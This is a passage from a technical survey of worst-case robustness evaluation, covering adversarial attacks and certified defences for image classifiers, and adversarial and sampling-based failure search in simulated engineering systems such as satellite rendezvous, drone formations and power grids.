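3. Divide the difference by 2δ and multiply by v, which gives a rough estimate of the gradient.
4. Average the estimates over many random directions.
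5. Move y in the direction that raises the loss, project it back into the allowed set, and repeat.

A true gradient describes the loss only very close to a point. SPSA measures the change over a finite distance, so small jumps and flat steps in the loss surface distort its estimate less.

SPSA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to about 10%. The starting figure is higher than in the other re-test because Uesato and colleagues built their own version of the defence and used its accuracy under a transferred single-step attack as the baseline. The two groups used different methods to get around the masked gradients and both ended near 10%, so it is unlikely that either result depended on the particular attack used.

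Gradient-based attacks were enough to break some defences. One denoising network had won a public competition in which it faced more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of it. It scored 75% on ImageNet against attacks computed on the undefended classifier. Those attacks had searched for weaknesses in a different function from the defended network. Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network and reduced accuracy to 0%.

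PGD-trained networks again held up. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of pictures. This supports the view of Mądry and colleagues that PGD is close to the best attack on such networks. The support is limited because SPSA also climbs from a point near the original picture and could miss the same distant peaks.

SPSA is also orders of magnitude less efficient than a gradient attack, so although it is useful for testing, it is impractical for generating attacks in every round of training.

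### Attacks designed for one defence

After these results, researchers increasingly tested new defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of papers doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them using only well-known techniques.

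They picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so thirteen out of thirteen does not estimate the failure rate for all defences. But they chose the defences before they knew the results, and they report every case. More broadly, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly show that most papers proposing defences are incorrect.

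One of the thirteen cases isolates the effect of the search especially well. The defence was a group of networks trained to differ in their predictions for the wrong labels, and its designers had attacked it with ten PGD steps of length ε/10. Those steps can move a pixel by at most ε, but the allowed range is 2ε wide. Tramèr and colleagues kept the networks and the limit of ε = 0.01 fixed and improved the search in stages. Each row of the table includes the improvements from the rows above it.

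| Change to the search | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 48 |
| Steps three times as long | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three runs per picture | 7 |
| A second attack, which starts from misclassified pictures | 5 |
| Repeats of the second attack on the remaining pictures | 0 |

Running PGD for longer than 250 steps made no difference, so someone who checked only whether the attack had converged would have concluded that the networks were 10% robust. An attack by Brendel and Bethge then succeeded on the remaining pictures. It starts at a misclassified picture well outside the allowed range and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original picture.

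In other cases the search was adequate but maximised the wrong function. One defence had a detector for each class. After the classifier chose a label, the detector for that label could reject the picture as an attack. The designers' attack fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, although only the detector for the chosen label mattered. Tramèr and colleagues ran a separate attack for each wrong label, which first pushed the classifier to that label and then raised its detector's score. With the detectors set to reject 5% of unaltered pictures, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

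Another defence flagged pictures whose scores changed unusually under random noise. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. It can detect standard attacks because they produce pictures that either lie very close to a decision boundary or have abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for changes that reproduced the scores of an ordinary picture from another class. After they also averaged over the noise, the defence detected none of their attacks.

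An implementation detail can hide the worst case. A defence based on error-correcting codes applied a logarithm and an exponential in succession, which cancel mathematically but make the computed gradients unstable. Its designers reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031. They also reported nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, which should have been a warning because an attacker can turn any picture uniformly grey at that ε. Removing the redundant operations and strengthening the attack brought accuracy at ε = 0.031 below 5%.

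### When an added defence weakens adversarial training

Several designers combined their defence with adversarial training and reported that the combination was stronger than either part, but re-tests often showed the opposite. The table lists four such combinations, tested on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of about 8/255. The first result is from Athalye and colleagues, and the other three from Tramèr and colleagues.

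| Component added to adversarial training | Original test (%) | Re-test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 80 | 30 |
| k-winners-take-all units | 50.0 | 0.16 |
| ME-Net (drops random pixels and reconstructs the picture) | 50 | 32 |
| A classifier built from the per-class detectors | 55 | 37 |

Ordinary PGD training gives accuracies above 40% in this setting, so every one of these combinations was worse than adversarial training alone.

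The clearest case is the k-winners-take-all network, in which each layer keeps its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the picture can therefore alter which units are active and make the loss jump. The designers intended this to make gradients useless to an attacker, but adversarial training uses the same gradients to generate its attacks. As a result, the network was trained against harmless changes and learned little about harmful ones. Tramèr and colleagues recovered a usable direction for the attack by averaging over 20,000 random points around the current picture at each of 100 steps.

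The effect resembles the masking that single-step training can produce, except that here the designers built the obstruction in before training began.

### AutoAttack and the limits of a fixed test

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Within weeks, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, published AutoAttack, a test that runs the same way on every network. It combines four attacks:

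- **Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy.** This version of PGD chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and halves them when the loss stops improving steadily. After each reduction it resumes from the best point so far.
- **Auto-PGD on a ratio of label scores.** It aims in turn at each of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- **FAB.** It looks for the smallest change that alters the label, instead of the most harmful change within a limit.
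- **Square Attack.** It changes the picture by random search and uses no gradients.

The second attack deals with a simple form of masking. Multiplying all of a network's label scores by 1,000 leaves every decision unchanged, but it pushes the probability of the chosen label so close to 1 that the computed gradient of the cross-entropy becomes exactly zero. Croce and Hein's basic replacement is

−(s_c − s_w) / (s₁ − s₃),

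where s_c is the score of the correct label, s_w the highest score of any wrong label, and s₁ and s₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same number cancels out. The expression is positive only if the network gets the picture wrong.

AutoAttack fixes its settings in advance, with 100 steps for each gradient run and 5,000 queries for Square Attack. It counts a defence as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds. This removed much of the freedom that designers of defences had to choose a weak attack or tune a strong one badly.

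Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 networks from recent papers. The measured accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had tested it using 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Accuracy under AutoAttack was also lower than all nine published results for defences that use randomness, by more than 10 points in seven cases.

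The next table shows why the test needs several attacks. It compares the accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, of networks by Mądry and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues (trained with extra data), Wang and Zhang, and Xiao and colleagues (k-winners-take-all).

| Network | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, score ratio | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
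| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same results on the first two networks, but on Wang and Zhang's network the choice of loss changes the result by about 40 points. FAB failed completely on the k-winners-take-all network, where its 79.28% is the accuracy on unaltered pictures. Square Attack, which uses random search, worked best on that network.

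AutoAttack reduced that last network's accuracy to 18.50%, but the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for k-winners-take-all reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version to 0.16%. The two groups may not have tested exactly the same network, since the published accuracies differ (52.4% and 50.0%). Even so, AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks probably missed most of the remaining weakness.

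Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum requirement for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Once everyone uses the same test, however, it becomes part of the optimisation. Even without intending to game the test, a group that tries many designs and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score selects partly for a low φ(x) and partly for a large gap between φ(x) and what AutoAttack finds.

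RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, allows for this by publishing two accuracy figures for each network. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes it as covering more than 120 defences and listing the accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known accuracy, which is the lowest that any attack has established. The same paper builds ensembles by automatically searching through combinations of AutoAttack's components. This search can improve the mixture but does not add an attack tailored to a new defence. AutoAttack is still in regular use, for example in Pan and Yao's 2026 comparison of fast training methods.

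### Exact worst cases on small networks

To learn how much an attack missed, we need the true value of φ(x), which an exact solver can compute for small ReLU networks.

Suppose an adversary controls one number y between −1 and 1, and the loss is

max(0, y) + ½ max(0, −y).

A gradient search that starts at y = −0.2 moves left to y = −1 and returns a loss of 0.5. The exact approach checks negative and positive y separately and finds maximum losses of 0.5 and 1. The true worst case is therefore 1, twice what the search found.

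Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, apply this idea to networks. Take a ReLU unit whose input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and whose output is r. They add a switch t that must be 0 or 1, and require

r ≥ z, r ≥ 0, r ≤ z − l(1 − t), and r ≤ u·t.

These conditions force r = z when t = 1 and r = 0 when t = 0. The whole network then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The solver either finds an allowed change that gives a wrong label a higher score than the correct one or proves that none exists.

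The number of switch settings can grow exponentially, which is consistent with the problem being NP-complete. Tjeng and colleagues reduce this number by working out the range of each unit's input over the allowed changes to a given picture. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit needs no switch. They get rough ranges by quick arithmetic and compute tighter ones only where these could show that a switch is unnecessary. They also rule out labels that can never have the highest score.

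These steps made the solver two to three orders of magnitude faster than the earlier *Reluplex* method at finding the smallest harmful change. It handled some networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units. On one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, it took an average of 3.5 seconds per picture, and for at least half of the pictures it did not have to branch on any switch. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the ranges without using the limit on changes to the picture, the average rose to 58 seconds. That network had been trained to be easy to certify, so these times are a poor guide to ordinary networks of the same size.

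For one MNIST classifier, Tjeng and colleagues found that exactly 4.38% of test pictures were misclassified or had a harmful change within ε = 0.1, and that the rest were provably safe within that limit. They also report that the solver found more harmful changes than a strong gradient attack for every training method and architecture they tested, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Two other MNIST results show the size of the gap. Wong, Rice and Kolter used an exact method to check a small PGD-trained network. Croce and Hein tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had trained for provable robustness. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96% and its verified lower bound is 93.32%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between the two.

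| Network and limit | Search | Accuracy under attack (%) | Proven value (%) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, ε = 0.1 | PGD | 97.66 | 96.7 | about 1 |
| Trained for provable robustness, ε = 0.3 | The designers' attack | 96.38 | at least 93.32 | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Same network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 95.32 | at least 93.32 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Same network | AutoAttack | 93.96 | at least 93.32 | 0 to 0.6 |

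These gaps are small in percentage points but larger as a share of all the errors. On the second network, the designers' attack produced an error rate of 3.62%, while the true rate is between 6.04% and 6.68%, so the published test found only a little over half of the errors.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) use exact methods to find the smallest harmful change to an input. They prove that adversarial retraining increased the size of this change by a factor of 4.2 on the examples they examined. A weak attack cannot explain this result, because the method does not depend on an attack failing. Uesato and colleagues cite this work as evidence that PGD is nearly optimal on small networks.

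The exact results are therefore fairly favourable to PGD, and they agree with Marro and Lombardi's finding that a combination of attacks came within a few per cent of the true distance. But they come from networks small or regular enough for a solver to handle. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that exact computation is impractical for large, normally trained networks. A network with an irregular loss surface is likely to be hard for both the solver and the attack, so exact results may be missing for the networks where the gap between the attack's result and the true worst case is widest.

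### Certified bounds from above

Between a fast attack and a slow exact solver is a third option, which gives an upper bound on φ(x). In the one-variable example, each of the two terms max(0, y) and max(0, −y) lies between 0 and 1. Without considering whether both can reach 1 at once, we can conclude that the loss is at most 1.5. Together with the search result, this gives

0.5 ≤ φ ≤ 1.5.

The upper bound is too pessimistic because y cannot be both 1 and −1, but computing it took no search and it cannot miss an attack.

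Better relaxations keep more of the network's structure. One lets the on–off switch t in the exact formulation take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The relaxed problem includes every real attack along with some impossible ones, so its maximum cannot be lower than φ(x). In the example, this maximum is exactly 1, but on deeper networks the errors tend to accumulate from layer to layer.

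A picture has a certificate if the upper bound shows that no wrong label can overtake the correct one. A picture without a certificate may still be safe, so the share with certificates is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while the share that survives an attack is an upper bound. Tjeng and colleagues suggest using the exact solver for pictures that survive the attack but have no certificate.

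The same bound can replace the adversary during training. As they point out, adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training minimises an upper bound. Certified training avoids false robustness in the guaranteed loss because the defender can reduce the upper bound by lowering φ(x) or by making the network easier to analyse, and neither hides an attack. But training to satisfy a pessimistic bound may reduce the network's accuracy. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for large changes. On MNIST, however, a network trained for provable robustness withstood AutoAttack best.

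### Randomised smoothing

Relaxations need access to every layer, and they become looser as networks grow. Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by certifying a different classifier built from the original network. This classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy with the original network, and returns the most common label.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value, and the network gives noisy copies the correct label with probability p, which is more than ½. An attacker now moves the picture by a distance d, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. This shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The shift does most harm if the region with the correct label is everything on one side of a flat boundary and the attacker moves straight towards it. In that worst case, the probability of the correct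 label falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution (unrelated to the loss φ) and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The correct label keeps its majority as long as

d < σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16, whatever the network looks like inside.

The guarantee is probabilistic because the defender can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. The defender uses a cautious lower limit for p, which has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, not to the original network's answer to a single picture.

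The number of noisy copies needed grows quickly with the size of the guarantee. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the picture by a total distance of 1.74. A guarantee that covers this change with σ = 0.5 requires p to be at least 0.99975. Even if every noisy copy received the correct label, the defender would need about 27,000 copies of one picture to establish that p is this high with 99.9% confidence. More noise would lower the required p but make the pictures harder to recognise.

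### What remains outside the tests

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the attack would probably have found a harmful change had one existed. Tramèr and colleagues stopped their attack on the classifier built from per-class detectors at 37% accuracy. They argued that the true value was close because the defence was simple, showed no sign of gradient masking, and lost only one more point of accuracy when they doubled the number of steps and used ten restarts. These reasons are sensible, but more steps had also stopped helping against the group of diverse networks, at 10% accuracy, before other searches brought its accuracy to zero.

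A certificate removes this uncertainty only for the changes and pictures it covers. A proof that no pixel change of up to 0.1 alters the label of a particular handwritten digit does not cover a change of 0.11, a small rotation, or a digit that was not in the test set. Uesato and colleagues note that their own measure has the same limit, because it averages over local neighbourhoods of known inputs and so gives only a lower bound on the loss at the worst input overall.

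## Simulated engineering systems: stored counterexamples and sampling

Engineers use a simulator to compute the loss f(x, y) that a disturbance y, such as a gust of wind or a power failure, would cause for a design x. These disturbances can be large, so a local search can miss the worst case in more ways than it can with small changes to an image.

In 2022, Dawson and Fan tested their method on a problem in which one satellite, the chaser, has to catch up with another, the target. The design x is a planned path together with the settings of the controller that follows it. The disturbance y is the chaser's starting position and velocity, six numbers that can each vary within a fixed range. In the first mission, the chaser must come within 0.1 metres of the target but stay at least 2 metres away until its speed is below 0.1 metres per second. The second mission also requires the chaser to remain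 between 2 and 3 metres from the target for at least ten seconds.

These requirements are written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Every requirement has a margin, which is positive if the run satisfies it and negative if the run violates it. For "eventually come within 0.1 metres", the margin is 0.1 metres minus the shortest distance reached during the run. If two requirements must both hold, their joint margin is the smaller of the two margins. The loss is the negative of the overall margin, plus a small penalty for fuel use.

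Maxima and minima have kinks where two values tie, so Dawson and Fan replace max(a, b) with the smooth expression (1/k) ln(eᵏᵃ + eᵏᵇ), which approaches the true maximum as k grows. They also write the simulator in software that differentiates programs automatically. Both players can then follow gradients through the whole 200-second run.

### Adding each new failure to a stored set

Dawson and Fan call their method counterexample-guided optimisation. It works as follows.

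1. Draw N₀ disturbances at random from the allowed set Y and store them. This is the initial counterexample set.
2. Set the record of the previous worst disturbance to "none".
3. Start a round, up to a maximum of M rounds.
4. Find the plan x that minimises the average of f(x, y) over the stored set.
5. Hold x still and search for the disturbance ŷ that maximises f(x, ŷ).
6. If ŷ is the same as in the previous round, stop.
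7. Otherwise, record ŷ as the previous worst disturbance, add it to the set, and return to step 3.
8. At the end, return the latest plan and the stored set.

Without the search for ŷ, this method reduces to domain randomisation, in which the defender optimises over random disturbances. Domain randomisation usually needs many more stored disturbances, because most random ones are harmless.

The algorithm stops when two searches in a row give the same answer. A worse disturbance may still exist, because the repeated answer shows only that the search has stopped finding new ones.

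Even a perfect search would not guarantee the best plan. Step 4 minimises the average loss, so the result depends on the proportions of the different counterexamples in the store, as in the worked example with two peaks.

If plain alternation between two local solvers converges, it ends at a local Nash equilibrium. The version with a stored set of counterexamples lacks that guarantee, because its final plan is a best reply to the whole set and may not be a best reply to the last ŷ.

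In the two-peak example, the max-min order in Dawson and Fan's printed formula would give 0, compared with 2.25 when the defender commits first. But the algorithm uses the right order, since it fixes x before it searches for ŷ.

### Fifty trials on each satellite mission

Dawson and Fan ran 50 trials per mission with eight initial disturbances and at most ten rounds. A trial counted as a failure if the final plan violated the requirements under the worst disturbance in the test. They mainly compared their method with domain randomisation over 64 disturbances.

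| Mission and method | Failures in 50 trials | Average planning time | Disturbances in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, counterexample-guided | 3 | 53.7 s | 8 random and 1 to 4 found by search (median 2) |
| First, domain randomisation | 14 | 114.3 s | 64 random |
| Second, counterexample-guided | 4 | 194.2 s | 8 random and up to 7 found by search (median 2) |
| Second, domain randomisation | 17 | more than twice as long | 64 random |

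Adding two well-chosen disturbances therefore helped more than adding 50 random ones. Dawson and Fan also tried a mixed-integer planner, which uses on–off variables to represent the logical requirements exactly. It could not solve even one instance to optimality within an hour. Given 1,000 seconds on the second mission, it found a plan that met the requirements in only 16 of the 50 trials.

The failure counts are less certain than the ranking, because Dawson and Fan do not say how they found the worst disturbance for the test. If they used the same gradient search as in step 5, a better search might have caused more of the plans to fail. Such a test would also favour the counterexample-guided plans over the domain-randomised ones, because only the counterexample-guided plans were trained against that search. Only six numbers were uncertain, so searching from a few thousand random starting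 points per plan would have been a simple check.

Every run of the algorithm converged in fewer than ten rounds, including the seven that produced failed plans, so an engineer could not have used convergence to tell the good plans from the bad ones.

### Drawing failures at random instead of maximising

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, replace both searches with random sampling. They start from a prior p₀(y), which states how likely each disturbance is before anyone considers the harm it does. For a given design x, they draw failures with probability

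p(y | x) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(f(x, y)).

A disturbance therefore comes up often if it is likely, severe, or both. They draw repaired designs by the opposite rule. For failures y₁, …, yₙ,

p(x | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(−average of f(x, yᵢ)),

where the prior on designs gives low probability to impractical ones. Each round draws several designs against the current failures, picks the design that copes best, and then draws new failures against it.

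To sample from these distributions, they use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that take a random walk whose long-run visits follow the desired probabilities. Their main version takes Langevin steps:

1. Compute the slope of ln p₀(y) + f(x, y) with respect to y.
2. Propose a move of τ times this slope, plus Gaussian noise with variance 2τ in each component.
3. Accept or reject the move at random, using a formula that corrects for errors caused by the finite step. After a rejection, stay put.

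The noise sometimes moves the walk downhill, which lets it cross to another peak. Without noise, the method would be gradient ascent on likelihood and severity combined, and it would stop at the first peak it reached. Running several walks from different starting points also helps find other peaks.

Tempering makes such crossings easier. The sampler multiplies f by a factor λ that rises from 0 to 1 over the rounds. At λ = 0, it draws from the prior alone, so the walks spread out before they can get stuck near peaks of the loss. Dawson and Fan included tempering as a precaution but found that none of their problems needed it. In many runs, they also switched to plain gradient descent for the last few rounds, because random noise leaves the design slightly short of its best.

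### A comparison on 100,000 random cases

The three tasks in the main comparison involved a team of robots searching for others that try to hide, a formation of drones in wind, and a power grid.

In the formation task, up to ten drones must reach a goal while staying in radio contact, and 1,280 numbers describe the disturbance. In the grid task, x sets the generators and y gives the condition of every transmission line. Under the prior, each line has an independent 5% chance of failing. The two grids have 20 and 80 lines.

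Dawson and Fan compared their sampler with domain randomisation and with alternating gradient search, which updated a population of designs and a population of failures in turn. All methods used the same population sizes and total number of samples. Each method produced a final design and a set of predicted failures, and the researchers then tested each design on 100,000 disturbances drawn at random from the prior.

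Under both older methods, the final design in the formation and power-grid tasks appeared to cope with every predicted failure, but random tests produced a long tail of high-loss cases. This is an especially clear example of false robustness, because random draws exposed failures that a gradient adversary had missed. In the hide-and-seek task, alternating gradient search found useful failures, while domain randomisation did not. Only the sampler, with or without gradients, predicted failures that matched the worst random cases in all three tasks.

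The designs themselves improved less consistently. The sampler's formation design was much better than either alternative. Its grid design had far fewer cases with very high losses, but a higher loss in the best cases because protection against outages makes electricity more expensive to generate. In the hide-and-seek task, its design was slightly better than the one from alternating gradient search but no better than the one from domain randomisation, which sometimes had a lower average loss. Dawson and Fan suggest training on a mixture of sampled failures and ordinary random cases.

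Gradients made the sampler converge faster on most tasks, although computing them typically doubled or tripled the running time. The same method can use random proposals when the simulator is not differentiable.

### Likely failures and the single worst one

Sampling finds more kinds of failure partly because it has a different goal from maximisation. Suppose one disturbance causes a loss 3 units higher than another but is 1,000 times less likely under the prior. The higher loss multiplies its sampling weight by e³, or about 20, so it is drawn about one-fiftieth as often. If these were the only two failures, ten independent draws would have about an 18% chance of including the worse one.

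The units of the loss therefore affect how much unlikely disasters count. If the designer multiplied f by 10, the factor would become e³⁰, about ten trillion, and the worse failure would dominate. In a min-max problem, multiplying the loss by a positive constant wouldn't change the solution.

There is still a good case for weighing disturbances by their likelihood. Another task in the 2023 study is an F-16 fighter with a system that pulls it out of a dive. The starting altitude is normally distributed with a mean of 1,500 feet and a standard deviation of 200, and roll, pitch and their rates of change are also normally distributed. A normal distribution has no hard limits, so the possible starting states include a jet pointing straight down just above the ground. No controller can save that jet, so the worst-case value φ(x) would be terrible for every design. An engineer then has to either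 limit the allowed set Y or weigh disturbances by their probability.

This requires a believable prior, which Dawson and Fan acknowledge as a notable limitation. Giving each line an independent 5% chance of outage may describe worn equipment fairly well, but one storm can take down several neighbouring lines at once. Such a combination would be extremely unlikely under the prior, so the sampler would rarely draw it.

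The walks can also take a long time to move between separate peaks. This time generally grows exponentially with the depth of the valley between them, so a walk may spend a whole experiment near one kind of failure. Tempering and parallel walks make this less likely but cannot rule it out.

The theoretical guarantee offers little reassurance here. In the main text, the number of steps per round grows in proportion to d² ln(1/ε), where d is the number of variables and ε the permitted error in the sampling distribution. That expression leaves out a factor that appears in the appendix,

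e^(40LR²),

where L is the fastest rate at which the gradient of the loss can change, and R is the radius of the region outside which the prior must fall off strongly. L measures how rough the loss is. With L = 1 and R = 1, the factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The guarantee also requires the logarithm of the prior to curve more strongly than L outside that region, so that the prior dominates the loss far from the centre.

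The experiments used far smaller numbers. The listed settings for the formation task are five walks, 50 rounds and five steps per round. The case for the sampler therefore depends on its experimental results.

### RADIUM and the problem of outdated failures

*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) extends the method to vehicles and robots that steer by camera. It describes two ways that training on failures found by an adversary can go wrong. Greedy searches tend to find many versions of the same failure, so the defender overfits to them and may become less robust overall. Failures found before a repair also go out of date, so designers can become overconfident when the system handles every failure on record.

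RADIUM therefore draws new failures after every repair. It also changes the weight that severity receives. With a failure threshold J*, the probability of drawing y is now proportional to

p₀(y) · exp(−[J* − f(x, y)]₊).

The bracket is a smooth function that equals J* − f below the threshold and levels off at −1 above it. Beyond the threshold, extra severity therefore raises a disturbance's weight by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7. A minor collision and a catastrophic one appear almost equally often if they are equally likely. This suits a designer who wants to lower the failure rate, but it takes the method further from searching for φ(x).

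Dawson and colleagues accordingly measured success by the failure rate on 1,000 random disturbances, along with the average and the highest or near-highest loss. On tasks without cameras, RADIUM with gradients did better than domain randomisation and alternating gradient search. On tasks with cameras, alternating gradient search failed about as often as methods without gradients. The researchers suspect that the gradients were poor because a small movement can make one object hide another, which changes the image abruptly. RADIUM's accept-or-reject step protects it from the large moves in the wrong direction that such gradients produce.

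On a simulated highway, the repaired driving controller became less aggressive and avoided a risky overtaking manoeuvre. A lower crash rate may therefore come from the controller attempting less. A designer who wants to prevent this has to penalise excessive caution in the loss.

Both studies support sampling, but they come from one research group, which also wrote the simulators and implemented the methods it compared its own with.

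### How much random tests can establish

Suppose a finished design passes n independent random tests without a failure. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For n = 100,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.00003. A clean record therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.00003, or roughly 3/n. That is strong enough for many purposes, but it still allows for about 30 failures in a million flights.

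Sampling gives no upper limit on φ(x). About 90% of the time, all 100,000 tests would miss a set of disturbances with a total probability of one in a million, and the loss in that set could be arbitrarily high.

This example treats each of the smaller power grid's 20 lines as either working or failed, with a 5% chance of failure. The table shows how often a particular combination of lines would fail while all the others still worked.

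| Lines in the combination | Probability | Expected appearances in 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00099 | 99 |
| 3 | 0.000052 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.0000028 | 0.28 |

If one particular set of four lines brings down the grid, 100,000 random tests have about a 76% chance of missing it, but an attacker who knows which lines matter would choose them deliberately.

The same reasoning applies to the highest loss seen in the tests. With 95% confidence, a new random case has less than a 0.00003 chance of exceeding it. Dawson and Fan report that their sampler accurately predicted a design's worst-case performance, but they compare that prediction with an extreme percentile of the loss under the prior, which may be well below φ(x).

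The calculation also assumes that the engineer finished the design before the tests. If the engineer uses the failures to improve the design and then repeats the same 100,000 cases, those cases become another stored set, and passing them all no longer supports the bound.

### Rare events and stored scenarios

Engineers can estimate small failure probabilities without millions of random runs. One method, importance sampling, draws disturbances from a distribution that makes failures more common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. On the 20-line grid, raising each line's chance of failure from 5% to 20% would make a particular four-line outage about 16 times as common, so each occurrence would count for about one-sixteenth as much.

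The sampling distribution has to be chosen carefully. Raising each line's chance of failure to 50% would make the same outage rarer than it was at 5%, because the outage also requires the other 16 lines to keep working. Dawson and colleagues point out that importance sampling works especially poorly when there are many variables, since failures become sparse in the space it has to cover.

Subset simulation breaks a rare event into steps. It first finds the worst tenth of cases, then explores around them to find the worst tenth of those, and so on. Five steps reach events with a probability of one in 100,000. With 1,000 runs per step, this takes about 5,000 runs, whereas 5,000 random runs would contain no such event about 95% of the time. However, each step starts from cases whose loss is already fairly high, so the first step can exclude a narrow peak surrounded by harmless disturbances.

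The scenario approach does not require an explicit prior. *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (Crespo, Stanford and Alexandrov, 2025) uses n recorded or simulated scenarios to search for the cheapest design that meets the requirements in all or most of them. If the scenarios are independent draws from the same source, scenario theory gives an upper bound on the probability that the design will fail the requirements in a new one. The bound holds for any n and any distribution, and it needs no further test data. Like the bound from random tests, it limits the probability of a failure but not the harm a failure could cause.

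A design can also overfit the scenarios used to optimise it. Crespo and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which the design is a region of the plane that must enclose 500 random points while covering as little area as possible. To prevent overfitting, they sometimes replaced each point with 81 slightly shifted copies. They tested each region on 20,000 new points. The last column counts a new point as a failure if more than 5% of its shifted copies fall outside the region.

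| Copies per point | Points the design may ignore | Area | New points outside (%) | Failures after small shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 22.26 | 8.76 | 14.6 |
| 1 | none | 77.68 | 1.60 | 3.09 |
| 81 | 5% | 34.01 | 5.41 | 8.34 |
| 81 | none | 91.36 | 0.90 | 1.64 |

The region that enclosed all 500 original points missed 1.6% of new ones. Training on shifted copies of the points nearly halved the miss rate but increased the region's area by 18%. The smallest region was almost ten times as likely to miss a new point as the largest.

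Simulating 81 copies of every scenario takes a lot of computation for a real structure such as an aircraft wing. Crespo and colleagues therefore propose a single adversarial copy of each of the scenarios closest to failure. They find it by moving from the scenario along the gradient of the requirement to the edge of the permitted neighbourhood. The method closely resembles a single-step attack on an image, and in both, one gradient may be a poor guide where the loss surface bends. The researchers accurately call the resulting disturbance *locally* worst-case.

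One of their wing designs, optimised on 50 scenarios, had no failures when tested on 10,000 random samples. By the calculation above, its failure probability under the same sampling distribution is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence.

### Recent studies with fixed or shallow searches

Some recent researchers generate bad cases once and then reuse them. In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write fast approximate algorithms for routing traffic through a computer network. They start with a Microsoft algorithm that sends small demands along the shortest path and optimises the rest. They use an analysis tool to find the traffic patterns on which this algorithm performs worst, and score every new algorithm on those patterns.

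The tool needs a mathematical model of the algorithm it attacks, and the language models that Karimi and colleagues tried could not produce one. The researchers therefore generated the harmful patterns only for the original algorithm and reused them for all its successors. They acknowledge that generating new patterns in every round would be ideal.

The researchers report about 28 times better worst-case performance than FunSearch, an earlier method that scores algorithms on random inputs. This supports their argument that harmful patterns are more useful than random ones for improving algorithms, and it agrees with the satellite results. The comparison is weaker evidence about the new algorithms' own worst cases. One of them serves large demands first, which fixes a known weakness of the original, but the researchers note that its mistakes do more damage. Traffic that exploits those mistakes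 may not resemble anything in the stored set.

Other studies run new searches, but short ones. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a central planner with two kinds of market in a simulated economy of 150 sectors. An adversary searches ten settings, including data noise, corruption and attacks on transport, for values that make the planner do worse than the stronger market. None of its five searches found any.

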